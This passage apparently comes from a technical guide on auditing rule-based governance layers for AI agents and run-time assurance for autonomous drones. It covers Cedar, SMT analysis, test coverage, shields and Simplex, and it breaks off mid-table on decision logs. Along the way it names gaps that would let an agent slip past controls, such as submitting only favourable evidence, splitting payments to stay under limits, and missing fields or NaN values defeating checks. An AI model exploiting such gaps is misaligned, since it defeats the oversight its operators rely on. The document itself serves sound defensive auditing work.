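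Rule 5 currently has no effect, because rule 1 already permits everything that rule 5 permits. But if the company cuts rule 1's limit to €100, rule 5 will still permit payments of up to €200.

### A decision function that settles conflicts

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, a preprint from September, describe a layer whose decisions do not depend on the order of the rules. Each rule has a condition, a decision (deny, review or allow, in their terms) and sometimes a list of required evidence, such as an approved change ticket. Let Q(x) be the set of rules whose conditions match the proposed action x. Let G(x) be true if the layer has accepted all the evidence that those rules require. Then the decision is:

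- **deny** if Q(x) contains a deny rule;
- otherwise **review** if Q(x) contains a review rule, or G(x) is false, or Q(x) is empty;
- otherwise **allow**.

Under this function, the €400 payment without an invoice goes to a person because Q(x) is empty. The rent also goes to a person, because review outranks allow. This is safe, but rule 4 then has no effect on the payment it was written for. To release the rent without review, the company has to add an exception to rule 2.

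The function's main property, which Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call deny dominance, has a short proof. If a deny rule r matches x, then r is in Q(x), so the decision is deny. Adding other rules cannot remove r from Q(x), so the decision is still deny. The order of the rules is irrelevant because the function checks only whether Q(x) contains a deny rule. An auditor can therefore check a prohibition without reading the hundreds of permissions around it.

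The proof covers only deny rules that match, and a rule may fail to match because the software cannot evaluate it. Cedar, a rule language developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), ignores any rule that produces an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Suppose one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If a request for a refund under $500 has no order date, Cedar may ignore the prohibition and permit the refund. Smith and Pai recommend instead that an error in a check should block the action. Cedar's optional validator catches most such errors before the rules go into service, provided the live data has the declared form. The auditor should confirm that the company runs the validator and also send the engine some requests with missing fields.

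The second property, evidence monotonicity, means that an agent cannot improve its result by losing evidence. Under G(x), each required type of document must have at least one accepted item. Removing items can make that condition false but never true, so a decision to allow either stands or becomes a review. Because the rule requires specific types, an agent also cannot substitute ten weak documents for the required one.

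This reasoning works if the layer judges each document separately, but VeriWeave also checks whether documents contradict each other. Suppose the agent holds an invoice and a warehouse note recording that the goods never arrived. If it submits both, the layer may reject the invoice and refer the payment. If it submits only the invoice, the layer finds no contradiction and may allow the payment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' claim that removing evidence cannot create a new allow decision therefore looks too strong for this case. The layer could avoid the problem by fetching the warehouse note itself.

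VeriWeave also has a small learned part. A formula fitted to synthetic data gives each document a trust score, and the layer accepts a document only if its score reaches a threshold (0.76 in the reported results). The scores separate good evidence from bad quite well but are unreliable as probabilities, with an average calibration error of about 23 percentage points. An auditor can verify the decision function by reading it but has to test the trust score.

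### Searching for faults with a solver

Four yes-or-no facts have sixteen combinations, few enough to list on a page, but forty have about a trillion. Programs called SMT solvers can often handle rule sets this large. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents an authorisation language designed so that software can translate its rules into such formulas. Each rule either permits or forbids requests. The engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches it or if no permit rule does, and the order of the rules makes no difference. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, proved these properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They claim that Cedar is the first authorisation language with a translation that is always faithful and always gives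 the solver a question it can settle.

The auditor could use the solver to search for a payment that the rules permit even though the account is not on the approved list. If one exists, the solver returns it. If none exists, the auditor has a proof that covers every possible payment, which no number of tests would provide.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of faults that this kind of analysis finds. One rule permits refunds only to customers who are in both the Gold and the Platinum tier, so it never permits anything. Another permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order size. A third gives discounts on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products, until an edit limits that exception to orders above 200 items. The added condition seems to make the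 rule stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, now gets the discount.

Rules can also mistakenly block access that should be allowed. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones, and the new prohibition on viewing private photos stops owners from seeing their own.

Even specialists write rules with such faults. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, ran a checking tool on all eight sets of example rules that Cedar's developers had published and found redundant or unintentionally overlapping rules in three of them. The largest set has 15 rules, and the typical query took less than a twentieth of a second. Torlak proved that the analysis is correct if the solver it relies on is correct, but the solver has not been verified.

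Cedar has no "refer" decision, so an auditor analysing the five payment rules could model "pay now" and "ask a person" as separate actions, each with its own rules.

A more serious limitation is that the solver checks the rules only against the questions somebody thought to ask. If a clerk types €10,000 into a rule instead of €1,000, the rules are still consistent. This matters more now that language models write rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that converts instructions in ordinary language into Cedar, and *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. Both systems analyse the rules before enforcing them, which should catch a rule that can never apply. But a workable rule that differs from what its author meant will probably pass unless somebody has separately written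 down what it must never permit.

### How many tests a rule needs

Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used alternative to Cedar, uses its own language, Rego. If Cutler and colleagues are right about earlier languages, an auditor cannot count on the same complete analysis for Rego and will have to rely more on tests.

A rule with three conditions has eight combinations of true and false, but four tests can show that each condition matters. For rule 1, with no standing contract in any of them, they are:

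- an approved account, €800 and an invoice, which the rule should permit;
- the same payment to an account that is not on the list;
- the same payment, but for €1,050;
- the same payment, but without an invoice.

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in one condition, and rule 1 should match none of them. If a programmer forgot the invoice condition, the fourth test would reveal the omission.

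Showing that each of three conditions matters takes at least four tests. Each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition. If each test is a dot and a line joins each pair, the three lines cannot form a closed loop, because each changes a different condition and returning to the start would mean changing one back. Three lines without a loop need at least four dots. By the same argument, n independent conditions need at least n + 1 tests, so a rule with ten conditions might need 11 tests instead of 1,024. Engineers who certify flight software call testing each condition this way modified condition/decision coverage.

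A computer could run all 1,024 tests in a moment, but a person has to decide the correct answer for each one, so reducing the number of tests matters.

The fourth test also exposes the gap when the auditor runs it against the whole rule set, since no other rule covers that payment. But the four tests miss the conflict over the rent, because none of them involves a standing contract. They would also miss a limit mistyped as €1,040. The auditor should add tests at exactly €1,000 and at €1,000.01, and then tests in which several rules match at once.

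### Limits on totals and sequences

None of the five rules would stop the twenty payments of €900. Cedar cannot keep a running total, because its designers left out loops and stored state so that decisions would be fast and always finish. Other software has to keep the total and supply it to the engine as a fact. The company could then add a sixth rule, referring any payment that would take a supplier's total for the past 30 days above €5,000. The first five payments of €900 would go through, and the sixth would go to a person.

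An auditor can easily prove that the agent cannot exceed this limit without a person's approval. The total starts at zero. The engine permits a payment only if the new total is at most €5,000, and the total can only fall when old payments drop out of the 30-day window. So if the total is within the limit before a decision, it is within the limit afterwards.

*Tether* (2026) applies the same kind of proof, by induction, to rules about sequences of actions of any length. A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it, so if the model makes an error, Lean should reject the proof rather than give a false guarantee. The experiments use 24 rules, seven of them just to protect secrets, and *Tether* warns that rule sets like this quickly become error-prone. The safety property that the rules must satisfy can be much simpler to state, so it is a good place for an auditor to start reading.

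The proof about payments assumes that the total is correct, but if the software keeps the total in memory, a restart may set it back to zero. Smith and Pai require the system to count from the execution times in its stored records instead, and to treat the limit as reached if it cannot read them. The engine may also compare simultaneous requests with the same old total. If the company has paid a supplier €4,500 and two requests for €400 arrive together, the engine may permit both, which brings the total to €5,300. A limit per calendar month would let the agent pay €5,000 on 31 January and another €5,000 the next day. A limit per supplier also lets the agent spread payments over many suppliers.

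Some harmful sequences involve no total. An agent might read a confidential file and then send an email, both ordinary steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most existing defences check one call at a time. It finds that the value of checking whole sequences depends as much on what the system records as on what the rule language can express. If the system doesn't record where the email's text came from, no rule can stop confidential text from leaving.

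### What VeriWeave's experiments measured

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their layer on 60,000 synthetic cases from areas such as healthcare, finance and public administration. Some included attacks, for example forged signatures or outdated evidence. The layer decided 98.9% of cases correctly and never allowed an action it should not have.

When the controls were then removed one at a time, false allows rose to 28.7% of all cases without the evidence gate, 21.2% without deny precedence, and 12.8% without the check that sends unknown actions to a person. Removing the contradiction check had little effect, with false allows at 0.08%.

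Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's answer key encodes the same evidence and review rules that the layer enforces. A correct implementation should therefore score almost perfectly. The absence of false allows is good evidence that the program does what its designers specified, even when somebody tampers with the inputs. But it provides little evidence that the specification is right, however tight the confidence limit on zero errors in 60,000.

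The percentages for the missing controls also depend on how many cases of each kind the designers included. With twice as many unknown actions in the benchmark, removing the check for them would have looked about twice as harmful. The experiment does show that the controls are not interchangeable, since removing any of the larger ones let through cases that the others missed.

In the same figures, the full layer was wrong in about 1.1% of cases, probably because the evidence gate rejected sound evidence. Those errors disappeared when the gate was removed. Accuracy was then 71.3%, and the other 28.7% of cases were all false allows.

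### Comparing the rules with people's judgement

For a second test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues created 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. They saved each system's decisions first. Two people then labelled the scenarios without seeing those decisions or each other's answers, and agreed on all 150: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. This agreement suggests that the scenarios were fairly clear-cut.

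VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar each matched the people's decisions in 120 of 150 cases (80%). Each engine's 30 errors were all false reviews, with no false allows. The three engines ran equivalent rules that were stricter than the people, so the result is no evidence for or against any of the engines.

Even with 80% accuracy, most of the engines' referrals to staff were needless. The engines held back 30 of the 80 harmless actions (37.5%), and these made up 60% of the 50 cases they referred. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that an overloaded review process may lead people to approve cases mechanically or bypass the governance layer.

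A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the people in 146 cases, or 97.3%, also without a false allow. It referred one action that the people would have allowed and three that they would have denied. The paper reports the model's false-review rate as 2.7%, which counts all four errors. By the paper's own definition, only the first error is a false review, so the rate should be 0.7%.

The evidence for letting the language model decide is limited, though a company might reasonably consider it on these numbers. A false allow was possible in only 70 of the 150 cases, which is too few to show that such errors are rare. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also did not report the model's results on the 60,000 cases with the attacks, so its score covers only cases in which nobody was trying to fool it.

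With the rule engines, an auditor can replay an old request and get the same decision, trace that decision to a rule, and search the whole rule set with a solver. A language model has no rule to inspect, and its next version may decide differently. The engines' 30 errors are also easier to correct, because someone can find the rules responsible, rewrite them, and see exactly which of the 150 decisions change. Measuring the improvement fairly would then require new cases.

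For high-stakes actions those advantages seem to me to outweigh 17 percentage points of agreement, but the gap is too large to ignore.

The model may be most useful outside the decision path. The company could run it alongside the engine and have a person review any rule where the two disagree. On these cases, that would have flagged at least 29 of the 30 needless referrals.

### Who decides that a rule is right

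A rule set can be complete, consistent and faithfully enforced and still permit actions its owner never wanted. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) defines this failure as an action that passes the authorisation check but lies outside the owner's intent. For example, an agent may have permission to issue refunds up to some amount, while its owner expects a manager to see certain refunds first.

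Their remedy is to consult more than one set of rules. One covers what the agent may access, another contains expectations that the owner has written and signed, and a third describes what the action does on the target site, including whether anyone can reverse it. The layer applies the strictest verdict. The owner can then record expectations that do not fit into a list of permissions, but the layer still cannot enforce unwritten ones.

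Somebody has to be responsible for the content of the rules. Smith and Pai require people to write and approve every change, and they forbid the agent to suggest any. AWS lets a language model draft rules from an administrator's instructions. The two approaches are compatible if the drafting model is separate from the agent and a person with authority over the payments approves its drafts. The auditor should ask for that person's name.

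Cases are easier to judge than rules. The auditor could give the finance director twenty payments close to the limits, such as the rent, the €400 without an invoice, and €999 to a supplier who joined the list yesterday. The director decides each one before seeing the engine's answer. Where the two answers differ, either the director has a reason to reconsider or the rule needs to change. If two directors disagree about a payment, the company has not yet decided what its rule is, and the engine should refer such payments to a person until the company decides.

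## Auditing the safety boundary and the fallback in physical systems

Rules for physical systems have to allow for momentum, so the drone's governance layer must intervene well below 120 m. An auditor checks whether the layer intervenes early enough and whether the fallback works from every state in which it might have to take over.

### The components that guard the policy

F3269, the aviation standard for run-time assurance, comes from the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving each function safe at the design stage. An aircraft may then carry a function that nobody could certify in the usual way, such as a neural network or a car part whose source code is unavailable, so long as trusted components surround it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues,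 in *ASTM F3269*, described four such components while the standard was still going through its ballot:

- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only what the other components may rely on.
- A safety monitor watches for misbehaviour and chooses which recovery to use.
- A switch connects either the untrusted function or the recovery to the controls.
- A recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state. On the delivery drone, this is the fallback that levels off and descends.

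In the draft, these components need the same assurance level as the function they guard would have needed. If a flight controller would require level A, the most demanding, so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery. The published scope leaves the level to a safety assessment, so the auditor should ask to see that assessment. Demanding the full level makes sense if the auditor assumes that the policy may propose an unsafe climb at any moment. An accident still requires both the policy and its guard to fail, but under that assumption the auditor can't rely on the policy to prevent one, and must treat the guard's failure rate as that of the whole system.

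The policy's proposal is itself untrusted data. In the draft, it went straight to the monitor and the switch, and the working group was still discussing whether to send it through the input manager first. The auditor can send the drone's layer malformed proposals, such as a velocity of a billion metres per second, an empty message, and the special value "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether "not a number" is greater than a limit returns "false", so a check that blocks only velocities greater than the limit would let it through.

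### Coverage at every operating point

The other central requirement in Nagarajan and colleagues' draft is coverage of the full range of conditions in which the designers want the untrusted function to operate. Each point in that range needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must develop it or disallow operation there.

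For the drone, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Situation | Does the monitor detect an excessive climb? | Does levelling off and descending work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland, light wind | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Air pressure rising quickly | No, the altimeter reads too low | Yes | Disallowed without a second height sensor |
| Strong updraught beside a tower | Yes | No, the air may carry the drone up | Disallowed |
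| Over a crowded park | Yes | No, the drone may land on people | Disallowed without another recovery |

The second row applies to a barometric altimeter, which infers height from air pressure. Near the ground, pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every 8 m of height. If the weather raises the pressure by half a hectopascal after take-off, the altimeter reads about 4 m too low.

When a table marks a situation as disallowed, such as flying into the updraught, the layer still needs a rule to keep the drone out of it. Each such rule needs its own facts and its own check, such as a wind limit before take-off or a map of places to avoid. The auditor should look for these in the layer, because an operator can easily leave them in the manual and never build them.

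The safety of a fallback can also depend on where the machine is. One of the examples in the draft, the German Aerospace Center's design for a low-altitude cargo aircraft, has a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. If it does, the layer ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Ending the flight is acceptable only if nobody is underneath, so an out-of-date map would make the fallback dangerous.

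Recovery actions can also conflict. If a drone is near its ceiling and another aircraft is just below it, one monitor might command a descent while another commands a climb. The draft requires the safety monitor to give the switch a single unambiguous choice, with a clear order of priority, but leaves the method to the designer. The auditor should trigger both monitors at once and see what the drone does.

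### Calculating the trigger height

Suppose the drone climbs at up to 5 m/s, the layer takes 0.4 s to react, and the fallback slows the climb at 2.5 m/s². The altimeter has a stated error of at most 2 m, and the engineers allow another metre for small changes in air pressure, making 3 m in all. The margin below the ceiling has to cover the distance the drone climbs before the fallback takes effect, the distance it climbs while slowing down, and the height error:

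margin = vt + v²/2a + e = (5 × 0.4) + 5²/(2 × 2.5) + 3 = 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 m.

Recovery must therefore start when the altimeter reads 110 m.

The four assumptions do not matter equally. This is how far the drone could overshoot 120 m if one of them turned out to be 20% worse:

| Quantity | Assumed | 20% worse | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb speed | 5 m/s | 6 m/s | 2.6 m |
| Deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 1.25 m |
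| Height error | 3 m | 3.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Delay | 0.4 s | 0.48 s | 0.4 m |

If all four were 20% worse at once, the drone could reach about 125.5 m.

Climb speed matters most because the slowing distance grows with its square. The auditor should find out what holds it to 5 m/s. If the only evidence is that the policy never climbed faster in testing, the auditor can't rely on that figure, and the governance layer or the motor controller has to enforce it. Limiting speed through the air is not enough, because a drone climbing at 5 m/s through air that is rising at 1 m/s gains height at 6 m/s.

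To check the delay, the auditor measures the time from when the drone passes the trigger height to when the motors respond. This includes any smoothing of the altimeter signal, the wait of up to a tenth of a second for the next check, the computation and the switch. The longest delay counts, so the test should run with the processor fully loaded. ASTM F3269 has a section on the order and timing of events and an appendix with a worked timing example.

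The drone may take longest to stop climbing on the return trip, when it is empty. It slows its climb by cutting thrust and letting gravity decelerate it, but the propellers have to keep turning to hold it level. That minimum thrust reduces the deceleration of a light drone more than that of a heavy one. To measure the height error, the auditor compares the altimeter with an independent instrument during a fast climb, because a sensor that is accurate in a hover may lag when the height is changing.

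A flight test can then check the sum. The tester temporarily lowers the ceiling to 60 m, so that recovery starts at 50 m, and flies a substitute policy that always climbs at full speed. With an accurate altimeter, the drone should peak at about 50 + 2 + 5 = 57 m. A peak of 59.5 m would pass, but it should concern the auditor, because something other than altimeter error would have added 2.5 m and used most of the allowance for that error.

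A fixed trigger of 110 m is lower than necessary when the drone climbs slowly. At 1 m/s the margin is 0.4 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.6 m, so a layer that recalculates the margin continuously could wait until 116.4 m. This gives the policy more room, but the layer now relies on the measured rate of climb, and somebody has to demonstrate the limits of that measurement's error. The designers must also decide when the policy gets control back. If that happens at 109.9 m, a policy that is still commanding a climb will trigger the fallback again almost immediately, and control may switch back and forth several times a second. Returning control at, say, 105 m would prevent this.

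### Fallbacks that have to work at short notice

The best-known system of this kind in use, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards a human pilot. It entered service on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He could not hear the automatic voice that warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, or his instructor shouting over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

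One rescue shows only that the recovery worked from one dive. To estimate the system's reliability, an auditor would need to know how many times it acted, how many of those actions were necessary, and how many times it failed to act when it should have.

The incident also shows why a warning is a weak fallback. A voice telling the pilot to pull up cannot be the recovery if an unconscious pilot is one of the hazards. ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, and Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of an experimental aircraft with a learning controller and a human safety pilot. But coverage then has to include the moments when that person is unconscious, or looking down at a phone like the operator of the Uber test car.

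An automatic fallback has a different weakness. It may sit unused for months and break without anyone noticing. Suppose the circuit that levels off the drone fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and only a test reveals the fault. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, a fault goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the chance that the circuit is already broken when the drone needs it is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Testing before every one-hour flight reduces that to 0.005%. The auditor should ask when the operator last tested the real fallback on the real machine.

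### Checking the backup plan during operation

Classic Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which can be very difficult for a machine with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. Neither controller has to be trustworthy in their design, because a decision module checks every plan while the machine is running:

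1. The main controller proposes a single command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with that command and ends with something the machine can safely do forever. A drone could land, and a group of aeroplanes could fly in separate circles.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the last plan that passed.

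The proof of safety is short. The machine starts with a stored safe plan. At every step, the decision module either replaces the stored plan with another safe one or continues with it, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow, however bad the two controllers are.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller stays in charge at every step if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

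They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards each other. The backup controller was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks forced much larger detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

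That last result deserves some suspicion. One of these aircraft covers half a foot in less than a thousandth of a second, and such a thin margin probably depends on the decision module predicting each flight with the same equations the simulator used. A real aircraft will differ from those equations by much more than half a foot. In a separate simulation of seven ground robots, Mehmood and colleagues did allow for sensor errors and disturbances, by calculating every position each robot might reach. The calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

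Checking many aircraft could take too long. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If it simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it would run at less than four times real time, so checking a one-minute manoeuvre would take about 16 seconds, while the aircraft choose new commands every two seconds. With a processor for each aircraft, the check would take just over a second. The stored plan takes over when a check is too slow, so the delay does not make the system unsafe, but the main controller would rarely be in charge.

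An auditor of such a system can skip the backup controller, but needs to check the decision module, the model it simulates with, the measured time each simulation takes, and the first stored plan, on which the whole proof depends.

### How a shield works

A shield does more of the calculation in advance. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe how engineers build one with their software.

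The engineers begin with a model of the environment, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. They keep the model manageable by including only features that matter for safety. For the drone's altitude limit, height might be enough. They then write down the safety property, for example that the drone never rises above 120 m.

Software next calculates the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability of eventually breaking the safety property if the policy takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step:

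risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest possible risk from s′),

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could follow.

Suppose the drone is between 100 and 110 m and climbs. There is a 0.5% chance that a gust carries it straight over the limit. Otherwise it enters the band from 110 to 120 m, where even descending carries a 0.1% risk. The risk of climbing is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. With some similar assumptions for the other actions, the results might be:

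| Height | Climb | Hold | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–110 m | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 110–120 m | 80% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The last step is to choose a threshold, say 1%, and turn the table into a mask that hides every action whose entry exceeds it. In the lower band the policy may do anything, and in the upper band it may only descend. Some shields instead let the policy choose freely and replace a bad choice afterwards.

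There may also be states in which every action exceeds the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's mask then offers the least risky action, which could still be very risky. Such a state has a monitor but no adequate recovery. The auditor should ask for a list of these states and find out how the drone could get into them.

### What a shield can guarantee

The 1% threshold applies to each action separately, so the drone's total chance of breaking its limit can be much higher than 1%. A policy could repeatedly climb from the lower band to the upper one and descend again. Every action would pass the test, but each cycle carries a risk of about 0.6%, and after 100 cycles the chance of having exceeded 120 m is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%.

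*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) also shows that δ-shields, a common type that judges each action by how much it raises the risk, do not guarantee any particular level of safety. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of model just described.

If the system starts in a state from which it can avoid all risk, a shield with a threshold of zero does guarantee that the system never reaches a bad state and that the shield never interferes with a policy that was already perfectly safe. But in the example above it would hide every action in the lower band except descending, so the drone would make few deliveries.

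Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit between zero and one, no shield can always keep a system within the limit without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose a robot goes through the left or the right door with equal probability. Behind each door it can take a safe action or one that certainly ends in a crash, and the permitted risk of a crash is 50%. A policy that takes the crashing action behind only one door is within the limit, but a policy that takes it behind both always crashes. When the robot goes left and chooses the crashing action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows the crashing action behind both doors, the system can exceed the limit. If it blocks the action behind either door, it interferes with a policy that crashes only behind that door and is therefore within the limit.

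The designers therefore have to choose, and they should give up some permissiveness for safety. Heck and colleagues build new shields that keep risk within a set limit and gradually permit more actions by learning from logged behaviour. In one simulated drone delivery task, a reward-seeking policy had a 24% chance of crashing without a shield. With the risk limit set at 20%, a δ-shield let every action through and the risk stayed at 24%. The zero-risk shield allowed only 20.7% of the policy's actions. The best of the new shields allowed 65.6% and kept the risk at 20%.

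A delivery drone that crashes on one flight in five would be unacceptable. With a risk limit of 1%, the same shield allowed only 21.8% of the actions, barely more than the zero-risk shield. For a more cautious policy, raising the limit from zero to 1% increased the share of allowed actions much more, from 55.4% to 83%. How much freedom a shield leaves seems to depend heavily on the policy, so these percentages are a poor guide to other systems.

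An auditor should also check when a learning shield updates itself. Heck and colleagues prove that changing the shield at every step can permit unsafe policies even if each version is safe by itself. Their method updates the shield only between runs, which for a drone would mean between flights.

### Auditing the model behind the shield

All these guarantees apply to the model. Heck and colleagues assume that its probabilities are exactly right, which engineers working from flight data can rarely claim.

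Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with a range that the data supports. Their shield assumes the worst values within those ranges. If the ranges contain the true values, the system stays within its risk limit under any policy that obeys the shield. They chose the ranges so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain their true values at once.

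Requiring all the ranges to be correct at once takes more data. Suppose the model has 1,000 transitions from one state to another. To be 95% sure of the whole set, each range can have at most a 0.05/1,000 chance of being wrong. If a transition never appears in n trials, the upper end of its range is then about 10.6/n, compared with 3/n for a single zero-failure bound, so the same precision takes about three and a half times as much data.

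Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also built shields on simple best estimates instead. With small and moderate amounts of data, these shields frequently missed the required level of safety, although they often earned high rewards. The cautious shields met the requirement. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, repeated for three trained policies, so the proof supports the cautious shields more strongly than the experiments do. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

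Their samples came from a simulator, so the 95% confidence applies to the simulator's probabilities. If the simulated gusts are gentler than real ones, more samples will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities. No number of samples can prove that an event missing from the data is impossible, so the engineers must either know in advance which transitions can happen or assume a minimum probability for any that can.

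An auditor can test a shield's model against recorded flights without knowing the policy. The auditor first checks whether the drone ever made a transition between states that the model gives zero probability, since one such transition refutes the model. The auditor then checks whether other transitions happened about as often as the model predicts, particularly near the ceiling, where most flights spend little time and the data is thin.

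The code that converts sensor readings into the model's states needs a separate check. If the altimeter reads 109 m with an error of up to 3 m, the drone may be at 112 m. Code that looks up only the 109 m reading will put the drone in the lower band, where the mask permits climbing. The code should choose the riskiest band consistent with the reading and its error.

### Reading a shield and counting its overrides

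A shield is usually a table of states and permitted actions, too large for anyone to review line by line. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn such tables into decision trees, which are short sequences of questions such as "Is the distance to the nearest vehicle less than 10 m?" The top tree sorts states into four groups: safe, where every action is permitted; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action exceeds the threshold; and unsafe, where the system has already broken its rule. Smaller trees show which actions the shield permits in one group of states, and a third kind shows the most likely ways a forbidden action would lead to an unsafe state.

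For a simulated car on a three-lane highway, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. In the two-level version, the top tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged about 45. The top tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, so an auditor who reads it is not relying on a simplified summary. The method works best when engineers supply useful questions, such as those about distance. Rieder and colleagues measured readability by the number of nodes and left a study with readers for later.

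Such a tree could expose a gap in the model. For example, if none of the tree's questions mentions wind, an experienced drone pilot would probably ask why.

Reviewers will also want to know how often the shield overrides the policy. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) aims to limit these overrides before deployment by splitting a robot's controller in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small neural network, with two layers of 32 units, which also reads simple safety sensors and chooses the final action. Software searches for regions of the small network's input range where it behaves safely whatever numbers the large model supplies. Outside these certified regions, a shield replaces any unsafe action.

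The shield is active for at most D × u of the time, where u is the uncertified fraction of the input range and D measures how strongly the robot's time is concentrated in its most visited situations. If u is 2% and D is 5, the bound is 10%. But if D is 50, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative, which could easily happen with a policy that always operates just under the ceiling.

Their bound on lost performance is weaker still, because it allows for the loss of an entire run's reward every time the shield becomes active. The robots did much better than this bound in simulated tasks, where Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations, few overrides and small losses of performance. The certification is statistical, and the certified region may include a small proportion of unsafe inputs, so an auditor should ask for that proportion as well as the region's size.

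### When the monitor needs judgement

The drone's ceiling is an easy case because height is a single number. A monitor that had to check whether a field is clear of children before the drone lands would need cameras and probably a trained network, and auditing that network could be as hard as auditing the policy. Critics can fairly ask whether run-time assurance only moves the auditing problem from the policy to the monitor.

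Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than a main controller because it can ignore how well the machine does its job. A delivery drone's policy has to find a good route to the customer, while its monitor only has to check whether the drone can still stop below 120 m. Corsi and colleagues argue that many robot hazards, such as collisions and leaving a permitted area, can be described with distances and positions from simple sensors, even if the task involves language and images.

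Designers can sometimes avoid a difficult judgement by using a cruder test. Uber's system never classified the woman its car hit in Tempe as a pedestrian, but a monitor that braked for any solid object moving into the car's path would not have needed to. It would also brake for the occasional drifting cardboard box, and hard braking on a fast road can itself be dangerous. Whether the cruder test is acceptable therefore depends on how often it stops the machine unnecessarily and on the consequences of each stop.

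The objection holds where no crude question is enough. If the drone can land safely only by recognising children in a field, and nobody can show how often it fails to recognise them, then that landing has no adequate monitor and the operator has to disallow it under the coverage rule. The company could still fly a route on which every emergency landing site is kept clear by a fence and a locked gate, because landing safely there would not depend on the camera recognising children.

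## Auditing the decision log

Tests show how the governance layer behaves only while an auditor is present, so the auditor depends on the decision log to see how it behaved over months of service. The auditor checks three things, since a log can pass any two of the checks and fail the third: that nobody has altered the entries, that every action has an entry, and that each recorded decision follows from the recorded facts and rules.

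### What a record has to contain

A good record lets someone from outside the project decide the case again. The table shows such a record for the monthly rent of €1,050, which rule 2 refers to a person and rule 4 permits. The company in this example ranks referral above permission and has adopted rule 6, which limits each supplier's total over 30 days.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Request 48213 from accounts agent, version 3.2: pay €1,050.00 to account ending 4417, "June rent" |
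| Time | 1 June 2026, 09:14:02 UTC |
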